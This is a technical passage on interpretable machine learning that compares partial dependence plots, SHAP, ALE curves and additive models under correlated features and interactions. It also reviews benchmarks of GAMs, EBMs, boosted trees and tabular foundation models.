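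A stronger result holds for individual rows when a feature has no interactions. A SHAP dependence plot shows a feature's Shapley values against the feature's own values. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proves that if no tree in the model combines the feature with another, every point on this plot lies on the feature's PDP after a vertical shift, even when features are correlated. If the model has a link function, the result usually applies on the link scale.

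The condition is stricter than additivity because it concerns how the trees are built. Model A is additive, but a single tree that represents it has to split on both temperature and type of day, and Mayer's proof doesn't cover that tree. One version of SHAP for trees uses the same shortcut as Friedman's fast calculation of PDPs, and that shortcut can give misleading temperature effects for such a tree.

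Mayer illustrates the result with 82,017 simulated insurance claims for injuries at work. In a model made of trees with one split each, the SHAP points and the PDPs had identical shapes. Being female added 0.32 to the logarithm of the expected cost, which raises the expected cost by 38%, all else equal. In a second model, only sex and the date had no interactions. Their SHAP points still followed the PDPs, while the points for the other features were scattered vertically, which is a useful sign of an interaction. For model B, the SHAP points for hot days are at 0 and 4.

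### Four additive explanations of the same neural networks

Tan and colleagues compared four ways to get one curve per feature from a trained neural network. The first two are the centred PDP and the averaged Shapley curve. The third, the distilled explanation, is a GAM trained to reproduce the network's predictions, much like a *midr* model without pair terms. The fourth, the gradient-based explanation, multiplies the network's slope in each feature by the feature's value.

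Tan and colleagues first used an artificial function with known interactions. One term was x1x2, with both features independent and averaging zero, as in model B. This interaction did not change the curves for x1 and x2. Another term was |x3| raised to the power 2|x4|, which doesn't average zero. Its average over x3 is 1/(2|x4| + 1), which adds a sharp peak to the effect of x4, falling from 1 at the centre to 1/3 at the edges. The PDP, Shapley and distilled curves all included some of this peak, but in slightly different amounts. Tan and colleagues say that all of these allocations are valid and that no measurement can show which is better.

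They then trained networks on five real data sets. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), a shorter paper on the same experiments, gives the typical error of each explanation against the network's own predictions. Units differ between columns, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Error against the network | Bicycle hires | Loans | Telescope signals | Pneumonia | Credit |
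|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled curves | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| PDPs | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged Shapley curves | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Gradient-based | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

For bicycle hires, the PDPs are nearly as good as the distilled curves, even though the distilled curves were trained to match the network. Most of the error there must therefore come from using one curve per feature. For loans, the PDPs' error is more than twice that of the distilled curves. Interactions alone can't explain that gap, because the PDPs would be the best additive curves if the features were independent. Correlated features are one possible reason, and Tan and colleagues also found that the PDPs were much too smooth.

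The results of adding pair terms to the distilled explanation support this reading. Measured against actual bicycle hires, the network had an error of 0.38, the distilled curves 0.98, and the curves with pair terms 0.60, so the pair terms closed about 63% of the gap between the curves and the network. For loans, they closed half of the corresponding gap. They made almost no difference for pneumonia and credit, where the one-feature curves already predicted as well as the network.

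Averaging Shapley values into one curve per feature can lose much of their accuracy. When Tan and colleagues added up each row's Shapley values, the error for bicycle hires was 0.37, about the same as the network's. When they used the averaged curves instead, the error rose to 1.02. For loans, it rose from 1.99 to 5.10.

Despite these losses, the curves may be easier to use than an explanation that includes interactions. Tan and colleagues recruited 50 people with some training in machine learning or a related field and gave each of them one explanation of the bicycle network. In the first stage, 24 people saw either five distilled curves or a decision tree four levels deep, which can represent interactions. The two explanations had similar errors, 1.07 for the curves and 1.16 for the tree.

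| First-stage results | Five curves | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Mentioned higher demand at rush hour | 42% | 0% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Calculated the effect of a temperature change | 33% | 25% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

In a second stage with 14 other people and only two features, one task was to calculate the effect of a temperature change at 11 o'clock. Everyone who saw a smaller tree got it right, compared with 14% of those who saw curves. But the smaller tree was less accurate, with an error of 1.30.

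The groups were small, and the study tested whether people could read an explanation, not whether they understood the network. For example, the correct ranking of the features came from the curves and the tree themselves, so a participant could answer correctly and still have a wrong idea of how the network treats temperature on working days. Nobody in the study saw heat maps, so the study doesn't show whether people could have used the pair terms that reduced the error from 0.98 to 0.60.

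## What the curves show when features are correlated

One-feature PDPs are guaranteed to be the best additive curves for a model only if its features are independent. Features in real data seldom are, since hot days tend to come in summer and heavy cars tend to have large engines. Correlation makes some combinations of values rare, and a PDP gives the model's predictions for those combinations more weight than the combinations have in the data.

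### Predictions where there are no data

A hypothetical bicycle-hire shop is in a town whose offices close for the whole hot season. Its records cover 50 cold working days with 5 hires each and 50 hot holidays with 15 hires each, but no cold holidays or hot working days. Model A, the additive model from earlier, fits these records perfectly, as do a model that uses only temperature and a model that uses only the type of day.

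| Predicted hires | Cold working day | Hot holiday | Cold holiday | Hot working day | Temperature PDP (cold, hot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 8, 12 |
| Temperature only | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5, 15 |
| Type of day only | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 10, 10 |

The three models make the same predictions for every recorded day, so testing their accuracy on the shop's records cannot distinguish them. But their temperature PDPs rise by 4, 10 and 0 hires. Half of the predictions used to compute each PDP are for combinations of feature values that the shop has never recorded, where the output depends on the type of model and not on the data.

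Each PDP is still a correct average of its own model's outputs. But readers want to learn about the shop's customers, or at least about the forecasts the shop will use, and half of the outputs in each average concern neither.

Extrapolation means predicting outside the range of the training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, blame it for the misleading results of several popular methods, including PDPs and ICE curves. They point out that if a medical model has features for sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. They argue that serious errors occur only when features are correlated and the model is flexible.

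They show how the errors arise with a simple example. They generated 200 rows in which the outcome was x1 plus a little noise. A second feature, x2, had a correlation of 0.9 with x1 but no effect on the outcome. A random forest trained on these rows roughly ignored x2 where there were data, as it should. Where there were no data, because one feature was high and the other low, its predictions changed with x2 as well.

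This happens because a tree has no rows to average in the corner where x1 is high and x2 is low, so its prediction there comes from a leaf that extends into the corner from one end of the data. In some trees, that leaf's rows come from the end where both features are high, and in others from the end where both are low. The forest averages all the trees, so its prediction falls as x2 falls. The ICE curves followed the true relationship fairly well within the data and departed from it outside. The neural networks' predictions in the corners, by contrast, varied widely from one trained network to the next.

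In a larger experiment, Hooker and Mentch used ten features and measured permutation importance, which is the loss of accuracy after shuffling one feature's column. Like a PDP, this measure relies on unrealistic rows when features are correlated. Features x1 to x5 all had a true coefficient of 1. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, their importance in random forests and neural networks ranked above that of the other three, and frequently above that of a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The order remained correct for linear models. When the features were independent, the rankings were consistent across all three kinds of model.

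The linear models had an advantage because the true relationship was linear, so they could extrapolate correctly. The experiment is also stronger evidence against permutation importance than against PDPs. The main effect on the PDPs was that the neural networks' curves varied more between data sets.

When features are correlated, a model can fit its training data well and still predict poorly for feature combinations the data don't cover. In *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Grömping (2020) trained two random forests with different settings on 2,000 rows with two features whose correlation was -0.9. Both had an R² of 95.3% on the training data. She then compared their predictions with the true function over a grid of all combinations of the two features, including corners that contained no training data. The mean squared error was 336 for one forest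 and 133 for the other, compared with 0.04 for a linear model with the correct formula.

Because ordinary accuracy tests hardly touch these regions, someone could also make a model's plots misleading on purpose while its forecasts stayed good.

### Averaging over similar rows

Averaging only over rows that actually have the given feature value gives the conditional average. Friedman rejected this fix because it mixes in the effects of correlated features.

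In the town with the hot-season closure, the conditional average is 5 hires for cold days and 15 for hot days. All three models give these averages, even the one that ignores temperature. The calculation includes no unrealistic rows, but the curve can't show which feature a model uses.

In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley and Zhu (2016) compare the two kinds of average using a decision tree with 100 leaves, trained on 200 rows that lie close to the line x1 = x2. The outcome is x1 + x2², so the true effect of x1 is a straight line and the true effect of x2 is a parabola. The conditional averages for the two features were almost the same curve, a mixture of both effects. The PDPs were also wrong. For low x1, the PDP was much too high because the tree badly overestimated the outcome where x1 is low and x2 is high, a region with no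 training rows.

Hooker and Mentch warn that it could also be strongly misleading to cut each ICE curve down to the range where its row is realistic and then average the pieces. The rows that contribute at higher values of x1 have higher values of x2, so the curve for x1 would again include changes due to x2.

Grömping avoids this by keeping the pieces separate. To make her stratified plots, she divides the rows into groups by the value of a correlated feature and draws a PDP for each group, only over the range that occurs in that group. This works well for one strongly correlated pair, but the reader must again follow several curves instead of one.

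### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu's own solution gives one curve. It averages *changes* in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. They call the result accumulated local effects (ALE), and the calculation for one feature goes as follows:

1. Divide the feature's range into K bins that contain about the same number of rows.
2. For each row in a bin, run the model twice, once with the feature at the bin's lower edge and once with it at the upper edge. Leave the other features alone.
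3. Subtract the first prediction from the second, and average these differences over the rows in the bin.
4. Add up the averages, starting from the lowest bin.
5. Centre the finished curve by subtracting its average height.

For a smooth function and very narrow bins, this becomes

ALE(v) = ∫ E[∂F/∂x1 | x1 = z] dz - constant,

where the integral runs from the lowest value of x1 up to v. The expression inside is the average slope among rows that really have x1 = z.

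The subtraction in step 3 removes the other features' own effects. If the function is x1 + x2², the difference for a row in the x1 bin from 0.3 to 0.4 is (0.4 + x2²) - (0.3 + x2²) = 0.1, whatever x2 is. Adding up these differences gives a straight line, which is the correct curve for x1. ALE therefore recovers the curves of any additive model, as a PDP does, but it moves each row only to the edges of its own bin.

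In the 100-leaf tree experiment, the ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola. Apley and Zhu then added noise and trained 50 neural networks, each on a new sample of 200 rows. The networks' cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, about the highest possible given the noise. Even so, many of the PDPs were too inaccurate to be of much use, while every ALE curve was close to the true curve.

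ALE also takes less computation than a PDP. With n rows, ALE takes 2n runs of the model however many bins there are, while a PDP with K points takes K × n. With 50 points, the PDP needs 25 times as many runs. For a surface of two features, ALE takes 4n runs and a PDP takes K² × n, so with 50 points per feature the PDP needs 625 times as many. On a laptop, with 100 points per feature, Apley and Zhu's two-feature ALE plots took less than a second each and the corresponding PDPs took about eight minutes.

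Apley and Zhu's real-data example is a neural network trained on 17,393 hours of bicycle rental data from Washington. One of its 11 features is the "feeling temperature", which accounts for humidity and wind. In the PDP, predicted rentals keep rising with this temperature even above 40°C. The ALE curve for the same network peaks at about 26°C and then falls, which they find much closer to common sense.

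That argument is weaker than it looks because the network also uses the air temperature, which is highly correlated with the feeling temperature. The ALE curve describes small changes in the feeling temperature while the air temperature stays the same. A hotter day changes both, so neither curve alone shows how hot weather affects rentals. Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE curve as the result of moving one feature across its whole range with the others fixed, since this would take the row far outside the data. The curve combines many small changes, each measured on different rows.

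ALE also has limits. It requires the feature's values to have an order, so an analyst must choose an order for a feature such as the shop's branch. It also requires rows between the extremes. The town with the hot-season closure has only cold and hot days, so a single bin must cover the whole range, and moving a row across it again creates the combinations that are missing from the data.

Even with plenty of intermediate values, wide bins in an ALE plot can move rows to where there is no data, while narrow bins contain few rows and give noisy averages. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricted designs for ALE plots as one of several ways to reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

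### Four curves for one function

If a model is additive, the PDP and ALE give the same curve. If it also has interactions between correlated features, they can differ even when the model is perfectly accurate everywhere. The simplest case is

F = x1x2,

where both features have a standard normal distribution (an average of 0 and a variance of 1) and their correlation is r = 0.9. Among rows with x1 = v, x2 then averages rv and has a variance of 1 - r². Four reasonable methods give four different curves for x1.

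To compute the PDP, we set x1 to v in every row. The average prediction is then v times the average of x2 over all rows, which is zero, so the PDP is flat.

For the conditional average, we use only rows with x1 = v, where x2 averages rv. The average prediction is v × rv = 0.9v².

ALE uses the slope of F in x1, which is x2. Among rows with x1 = z, x2 averages rz, and adding up these average slopes from 0 to v gives rv²/2 = 0.45v². This curve falls to the left of 0 and rises to the right. For example, rows with x1 between 1.0 and 1.2 mostly have x2 near 1, so raising x1 by 0.2 raises the product by about 0.2. Rows with x1 between -1.2 and -1.0 mostly have x2 near -1, so the same step lowers the product by about 0.2.

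The fourth method looks for the sum of a constant and two curves that comes closest to F on the data. A GAM trained on enough rows of this function would learn these curves. At the best fit, each curve must equal the average of what remains after subtracting the constant and the other curve, as in backfitting. By symmetry, we can try the same parabola for both features, c(x² - 1), with the constant r, which is the average of x1x2. Among rows with x1 = v, the average of x2² is r²v² + 1 - r², so the other curve averages cr²(v² - 1). The condition becomes

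c(v² - 1) = rv² - r - cr²(v² - 1),

which gives c = r - cr², or c = r/(1 + r²). For r = 0.9, this is 0.9/1.81, or about 0.50.

We can also add up the two features' curves under each method and see how much of the model's output the total reproduces. The variance of F is 1 + r² = 1.81. If both curves have the form cx², with the best constant, the average squared error is

1 + r² - 8rc + 4c²(1 + r²).

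| Method | Curve for x1, up to a constant | R² of the total | What the curve gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | flat | 0 | The average prediction if every row had this x1 and kept its own x2 |
| Conditional average | 0.90x1² | 0.34 | The average prediction for rows that really have this x1 |
| ALE | 0.45x1² | 0.980 | The sum of the average effects of small changes in x1 near real rows |
| Best additive fit | 0.50x1² | 0.989 | The contribution of x1 to the closest sum of two curves |

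The conditional averages do badly because they count the same effect twice, once for each feature. The PDPs reproduce none of the variance, even though another pair of curves reproduces 98.9% of it. This may partly explain why PDPs did so much worse than distilled curves on Tan and colleagues' loan data.

It may seem odd that a sum of two curves can imitate a pure interaction so well. The explanation is the identity

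x1x2 = ½x1² + ½x2² - ½(x1 - x2)².

The first two terms are additive, and when the correlation is 0.9, the last term is usually small because x1 and x2 are usually close together. The additive fit gives 3.9 both at x1 = x2 = 2, where the product is 4, and at x1 = 2 and x2 = -2, where the product is -4. Almost no rows lie near the second point, so the error there barely affects the R².

A GAM loses almost nothing by leaving out the interaction as long as the correlation lasts, but it becomes useless if x1 starts to vary independently of x2. An analyst with noisy data may not be able to tell beforehand whether the true function is the product of x1 and x2 or a sum of two parabolas, since the two functions are nearly equal on the available rows.

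Grömping objects to ALE's curve. She considers ALE plots "conceptually flawed" when correlations and interactions both matter, because part of the interaction ends up in the one-feature curve merely because the features are correlated. Her example is

F = 200 + x1 - 0.5x2 + 0.1x1x2,

where x1 averages 10 and x2 averages 50. The PDP for x2 is a straight line with a slope of 0.5, whatever the correlation. When the correlation is 0.9, the slope of the ALE curve rises from 0.14 at x2 = 40 to 0.86 at x2 = 60. When it is -0.9, the slope falls from 0.86 to 0.14. The function is the same in both cases, but one ALE curve bends upwards and the other downwards.

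Apley and Zhu defend this behaviour. In the example F = x1x2, small increases in x1 raise the prediction for most rows with a positive x1 and lower it for most rows with a negative one, so a parabola is arguably more informative than a flat line. They call the debate "largely academic", because nobody should interpret one-feature curves alone when a strong interaction is present.

Grömping's objection would count against ALE if the curve were meant to describe the formula apart from the data, but a PDP doesn't do that either. In her example, the PDP for x2 would be flat if x1 averaged 5 instead of 10. The PDP depends on the average of x1 over all rows, while ALE depends on its average among rows with a similar x2. ALE's average is the relevant one for small changes to realistic rows. The PDP is better for a deliberate change that would break the correlation, provided the model's predictions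 for the new combinations are reliable.

### How large the extrapolation errors are

Trained models also make extrapolation errors, which add to these differences in definition. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* measures these errors in the correlated simulation where the PDPs of boosted trees had a large bias. The true function is x1 + x2²/2 + x1x2, and x1 and x2 are again standard normal with a correlation of 0.9.

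The researchers compared each estimated curve with the true curve of the same kind. The true PDP is the straight line x1, since x2 averages zero. For ALE, the average slope at x1 = z is 1 + 0.9z, so the true curve is x1 + 0.45x1², up to a constant. The table gives the mean squared errors for x1 from tuned models trained on 1,250 rows, with the same rows used to draw the curves.

| Mean squared error | PDP | ALE |
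|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.281 | 0.016 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.005 | 0.002 |

For the boosted trees, the typical error of the PDP is about 0.53, on a curve with a standard deviation of about 1. The typical error of ALE is about 0.13, on a curve with a standard deviation of about 1.2. The GAM has small errors with both methods because its smooth terms extrapolate well into the empty corners for this function, though they are not guaranteed to do so on a real data set.

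More data reduced ALE's error by a much larger proportion than the PDP's. In a version of the experiment that kept a fifth of the rows for drawing the curves, increasing the total from 1,250 rows to 10,000 reduced the error of the boosted trees' PDP from 0.301 to 0.180 and the error of their ALE curve from 0.047 to 0.005. The PDP improved less because most of the new rows lie where the old ones did, so they add little information about the empty corners.

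These results show that ALE is much easier to estimate than a PDP when features are strongly correlated. They don't show that ALE is the better summary, because the two methods estimate different quantities. ALE loses its estimation advantage when features are independent. On the Friedman1 function, with 250 new rows for drawing the curves, the variance of the tuned boosted trees' curve for x1 was 0.094 with ALE and 0.028 with a PDP. When the researchers deliberately overfitted the trees, it was 4.66 with ALE and 0.11 with a PDP. ALE adds up differences over short distances, so small jumps in an overfitted model can accumulate.

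The two methods can also give similar curves in practice. Grömping modelled the fuel economy of 392 cars with a random forest and a linear model. Although engine displacement and horsepower had a correlation of 0.90, the PDP and ALE curves for the four most important features were fairly similar, except for horsepower in the linear model. Drawing both curves is an easy check. If they disagree, the analyst knows that correlated features affect the result, but not which curve to use.

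### Concurvity in additive models

Drawing a GAM's curves requires no unrealistic rows, but when features are correlated, the data may not determine which curves the GAM learns. In the town with the hot-season closure, the records show only that a hot holiday has 10 more hires than a cold working day. A GAM can add 4 hires for the heat and 6 for the holiday, add all 10 for the heat, or add 30 for the heat and subtract 20 for the holiday. All of these models fit the records perfectly, and each model's curves describe it exactly.

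This is an extreme case of concurvity, in which the curves of other features can exactly or nearly reproduce one feature's curve. The data then determine the sum of the curves well but not how much each curve contributes to it, so different fitting procedures can produce different curves for the same feature.

Concurvity is usually only partial. Suppose the shop's 1,000 days of records cover 495 cold working days, 495 hot holidays, five cold holidays and five hot working days. Actual hires vary randomly around model A's predictions with a standard deviation of 3. The true effect of going from cold to hot is 4 hires, and a GAM's estimate of it has a typical error of 0.95. If temperature and type of day were independent, the typical error would be 0.19.

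Nearly all the information for separating the temperature and holiday effects comes from the ten exceptional days. If the GAM overestimates the temperature effect by one hire, it usually underestimates the holiday effect by about the same amount. The two errors nearly cancel in a forecast for a hot holiday, and the typical error in the combined effect is still only 0.19. So concurvity can badly distort the curves while hardly reducing accuracy on typical days.

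Black-box models also have to divide the credit between correlated features, and their PDPs and ALE curves reflect the division that training happened to produce. The GAM's curves show exactly which division the model uses, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity.

For linear models, the usual measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor,

1/(1 - R²),

where R² is the share of one feature's variance that a linear formula in the other features can reproduce. It gives the number of times by which correlation multiplies the variance of that feature's estimated coefficient. In the shop with ten exceptional days, the correlation is 0.98, so the factor is 1/(1 - 0.98²), or about 25. Typical errors are therefore five times as large as with independent features, as in the example. In Grömping's car data, the factor for engine displacement is about 23.

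A linear measure can miss concurvity. Suppose x1 is spread evenly between -1 and 1, and x2 is equal to x1². Their correlation is zero and the variance inflation factor is 1, which normally means there is no problem. But a GAM can give x1 any curve, including a parabola, so a curve for x1 can do everything that a curve for x2 can. For GAMs, the measure therefore replaces the linear formula with a sum of curves:

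concurvity of sj = the largest share of the variance of sj(xj) that a sum of curves in the other features can reproduce.

The measure ranges from 0, when the other features can't reproduce any of the curve, to 1, when they can reproduce all of it. Its value depends on the curve's shape. In the example F = x1x2, the GAM's curve for x1 is a parabola. The best approximation using x2 is another parabola, r² times as steep, which reproduces r⁴ = 66% of the variance. For a straight line in x1, the share would be r² = 81%. An analyst can calculate the measure for the curve the model learned, or find the worst case by searching for the curve with the highest value.

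The simplest remedy is to leave out one of the correlated features. Apley and Zhu, for instance, omitted the date and the season from their model of bicycle rentals because both depended on other features. But the model then attributes the missing feature's effect to the remaining one. If the shop's GAM had no feature for the type of day, its estimate of the temperature effect would be very precise but close to 10 hires, although the true effect is 4.

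Penalties during training can also make the division more stable. One kind discourages large effects. In the town with no exceptional days, it would credit 5 hires to temperature and 5 to the holiday. Another kind discourages correlation between the curves' contributions, so it would push one curve towards zero and credit all 10 hires to the other. Both kinds produce definite curves, but in this case the division depends on the penalty rather than the data.

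Only additional information can establish how to divide the combined effect between temperature and type of day. If 100 of the 1,000 days were exceptions instead of ten, the typical error in the temperature effect would fall from 0.95 to 0.32. The shop can't create hot working days, but it can vary the features it controls, such as its prices, so that they no longer rise and fall with the season. Until the shop has such data, its owner can group temperature and type of day and report only their combined effect, which the records determine well.

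## How much accuracy additivity costs

Concurvity mainly distorts a GAM's curves, but leaving out interactions also makes its predictions less accurate, by an amount that depends on the data. Many comparisons obscure this loss because they don't separate plain GAMs, which have no pair terms, from GA2Ms, which do. An EBM is a GA2M by default, so its default scores don't measure how accurate one-feature curves are alone.

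### Friedman's two-leaf trees

The paper that introduced PDPs contains an early measurement of how much accuracy a model loses by being additive. Friedman built boosted models from trees of several sizes. The models made of two-leaf trees are additive because each tree splits only once, while the models made of larger trees can include interactions. Only the tree size differs between these models, so comparing them isolates the effect of additivity better than comparing, say, a spline GAM with a neural network.

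Two-leaf trees gave the most accurate model for 8 of 100 randomly generated functions. Their errors were on average 23.2% higher than those of the best tree size for each function. Most terms in these functions combined several features, so 8 in 100 is not an estimate of how often real relationships are additive.

On real data, additivity increased the error only a little for Friedman's income questionnaires but much more for his garnets, where the size of the increase depended on how the boosting penalized large errors. For the garnets, the additive models' error was 0.57 to 0.58 of the error from the best constant guess, compared with 0.43 to 0.48 for the six-leaf models, so it was roughly 20% to 35% larger.

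### Why the cost depends on the data

An additive model loses whatever the interactions would have contributed, but it also has less to estimate. Suppose the bicycle shop's hires follow

10 + 2x1 + 3x2 + c·x1x2,

plus random variation with a standard deviation of 3, and the owner has n days of records spread evenly over the six combinations of temperature and type of day. An unrestricted model estimates six averages, while an additive model estimates four numbers. Each estimated number adds 9/n to the average squared error of the forecasts. The additive model also loses the variance of the missing term, which is 2c²/3. It therefore forecasts better on average when

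2c²/3 < 18/n, or n < 27/c².

In model B, c is 4, so the additive model is less accurate with any usable amount of data. If c is 0.5, the additive model is more accurate until the shop has 108 days of records. With 60 days, ignoring the interaction adds 0.17 to its error, but estimating fewer numbers reduces the error by 0.30. With 600 days, that reduction is only 0.03.

The saving can be much larger with more features, because the number of possible interactions grows far faster than the number of curves. This fits the view of Seet and colleagues that GAMs are most competitive on small tabular datasets and lose the most accuracy where interactions among many features dominate.

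Random variation in the outcome also makes the loss of accuracy look smaller. With plenty of data, leaving out model B's interaction raises the typical error from 3 hires to 4.4. If the random variation in hires had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 3, the typical error would rise from 10 to 10.5. The GAM would be just as wrong about hot working days in both cases, but in the second its typical error would be only 5% higher than that of a model with the interaction.

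### From straight lines to curves to pairs

Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, compared many ways of training plain GAMs on 11 real data sets with 1,030 to 50,000 rows. They divided each model's error by that of a GAM made of splines, then averaged the ratios over the data sets, so lower numbers are better.

| Relative error | Predicting a number | Predicting a class | All |
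|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 1.68 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| GAM made of splines | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best GAM made of trees | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Replacing straight lines with the best curves closed 82% of the accuracy gap between linear models and random forests. Much of the accuracy gained by moving from linear regression to a black box may therefore come from curved effects, which a GAM can also represent.

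The best GAM's error was still about 13% higher than the forest's. The gap was larger for the spline GAM, at 19%, although both GAMs are equally additive. So a comparison that uses a weak GAM overstates the accuracy lost to additivity. Comparing against a random forest can also understate the loss, because a forest isn't always the best unrestricted model.

The forest's advantage sounds smaller in percentage points than as a relative reduction in errors, so supporters and critics of GAMs can each report the same result in their favor. If the spline GAM misclassified 10% of cases, the table's ratios would give error rates of 9.4% for the best GAM and 8.0% for the forest. The forest would then be 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the best GAM and make 15% fewer mistakes.

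In the 2013 study by Lou and colleagues, pair terms closed most of the remaining gap on average, but results for individual data sets are more informative. Koike tested EBMs with and without pair terms, along with a neural network and XGBoost, a popular program for boosting trees. The last column below gives the better score of those two unrestricted models.

| Data set | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | Best unrestricted |
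|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Bicycle hires (error) | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| Income above a threshold (AUC) | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so higher is better and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

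For bicycle hires, the plain GAM's error is almost two and a half times that of the best unrestricted model, and adding pair terms removes 85% of the difference. For house prices, the plain GAM's error is 17% higher than the best unrestricted model's, and pair terms remove the whole difference. For wine quality, it is 10% higher, and pair terms remove about half the difference. In the three yes-or-no tasks, the plain GAM's error is no higher than the best unrestricted model's.

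Koike did not tune any of these models, and careful tuning could change the smaller differences in accuracy. Tuning is unlikely to make the plain GAM competitive on the bicycle data, where the effect of the hour depends on the type of day.

### Comparisons with stronger black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned every model and used cross-validation, which took 68,500 model runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. Several of the same researchers had already reached that conclusion with five GAMs and six other models, according to a summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website.

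The finding contradicts the belief that only black boxes can be accurate, and it supports Rudin's view that a readable model is often good enough. Because of the word "strict", it is also compatible with a large loss of accuracy on some data sets, such as the bicycle hires.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine interpretable methods on 137 data sets with numeric outcomes and seven on 79 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. The ranking was consistent for numeric outcomes, led by EBMs and symbolic regression (a method that searches for a formula), but changed from one data set to the next for yes-or-no outcomes. This suggests that the choice among readable models matters more reliably when the outcome is a number. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy a user gives up by insisting on a readable model.

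InterpretML's documentation page *Explainable Boosting Machine* claims that EBMs are "often as accurate as state-of-the-art blackbox models". Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce the AUC scores that the library's developers give as evidence.

| AUC | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
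| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM scores highest or ties for highest on every data set, but these data sets are a weak test. Logistic regression, which has no curves or interactions, is within 0.003 of the EBM on two of them. On the third, Koike's EBM did as well without pair terms as with them. A model can lose little accuracy by leaving out interactions if the data contain few to learn. XGBoost also scores well below logistic regression on heart disease, which suggests that it overfitted a small data set and that better settings would have helped.

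A stronger test needs more data sets and better-tuned competing models. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting the others for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or not being a real prediction task. They tested 16 models, including the EBM with a range of settings that its developers chose. For most models, they tried the default settings and 200 random combinations, and also combined several tuned versions into an ensemble.

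After this treatment, the top four models in the main ranking were two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, and two boosted-tree programs, LightGBM and CatBoost. The EBM ranked below them, even with its pair terms. Without the ensembles, CatBoost would have come first. Erickson and colleagues also found that simpler validation methods favour models that already average several versions of themselves. The EBM does this by design, so a quick comparison with a single XGBoost model may overstate its relative accuracy.

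Their ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts wins and losses into points. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win about 91% of the time, and a gap of 100 means about 64%. Ratings don't depend on the size of each win. A model that loses every comparison by 0.0001 gets the same rating as one that loses every comparison badly, so a hospital or a bank can't tell from a model's low rank how much accuracy it would give up by using that model.

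An ensemble of EBMs may also be harder to read than a single one. Averaging numeric predictions, such as the number of hires, still gives a sum of curves and pair terms. But averaging probabilities generally gives a model that is no longer additive in log-odds, so readers can't get its exact predictions from the averaged curves.

### Tabular foundation models

The strongest competitors on small tables are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a great many tables. Given a new table, the network takes the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the missing outcomes, usually with no further training. In *TabArena*, one such model, TabPFNv2, clearly beat the other models on the 33 data sets small enough for it (at most 10,000 training rows and 500 features). *TabArena* discloses that some of its authors also developed TabPFNv2.

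Newer tabular foundation models have extended the lead. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, in the newsletter mindfulmodeler, gives them an overall win rate of about 83% in TabBench V2, a company's benchmark that compares them with boosted trees and tuned neural networks. On tables of 1,001 to 10,000 rows with both numeric and categorical features, the commercial research site AIMultiple measured an average AUC of 85.5% for the foundation model LimiX-2 and 83.4% for CatBoost, the best of the older methods. On larger tables of the same kind, the best foundation models averaged 89.2% and the best boosted trees 87.6%.

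These two benchmarks provide only indirect evidence about GAMs. If an EBM matched CatBoost on the mid-sized tables, its AUC would be about two percentage points below that of the best foundation model. The older claim that EBMs match the best black boxes mostly refers to random forests and boosted trees, which are no longer the best on most small tables.

But additivity doesn't explain the whole gap. A foundation model has also learned from other tables, which could help it even if the true relationship had no interactions. An analyst can separate the two effects by training a GAM to reproduce the foundation model's predictions, as Tan and colleagues did with ordinary neural networks. If this GAM predicts new outcomes nearly as well as the foundation model, the original GAM's problem was too little data rather than missing interactions, and the analyst now has a better GAM.

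### Measuring the cost on one's own data

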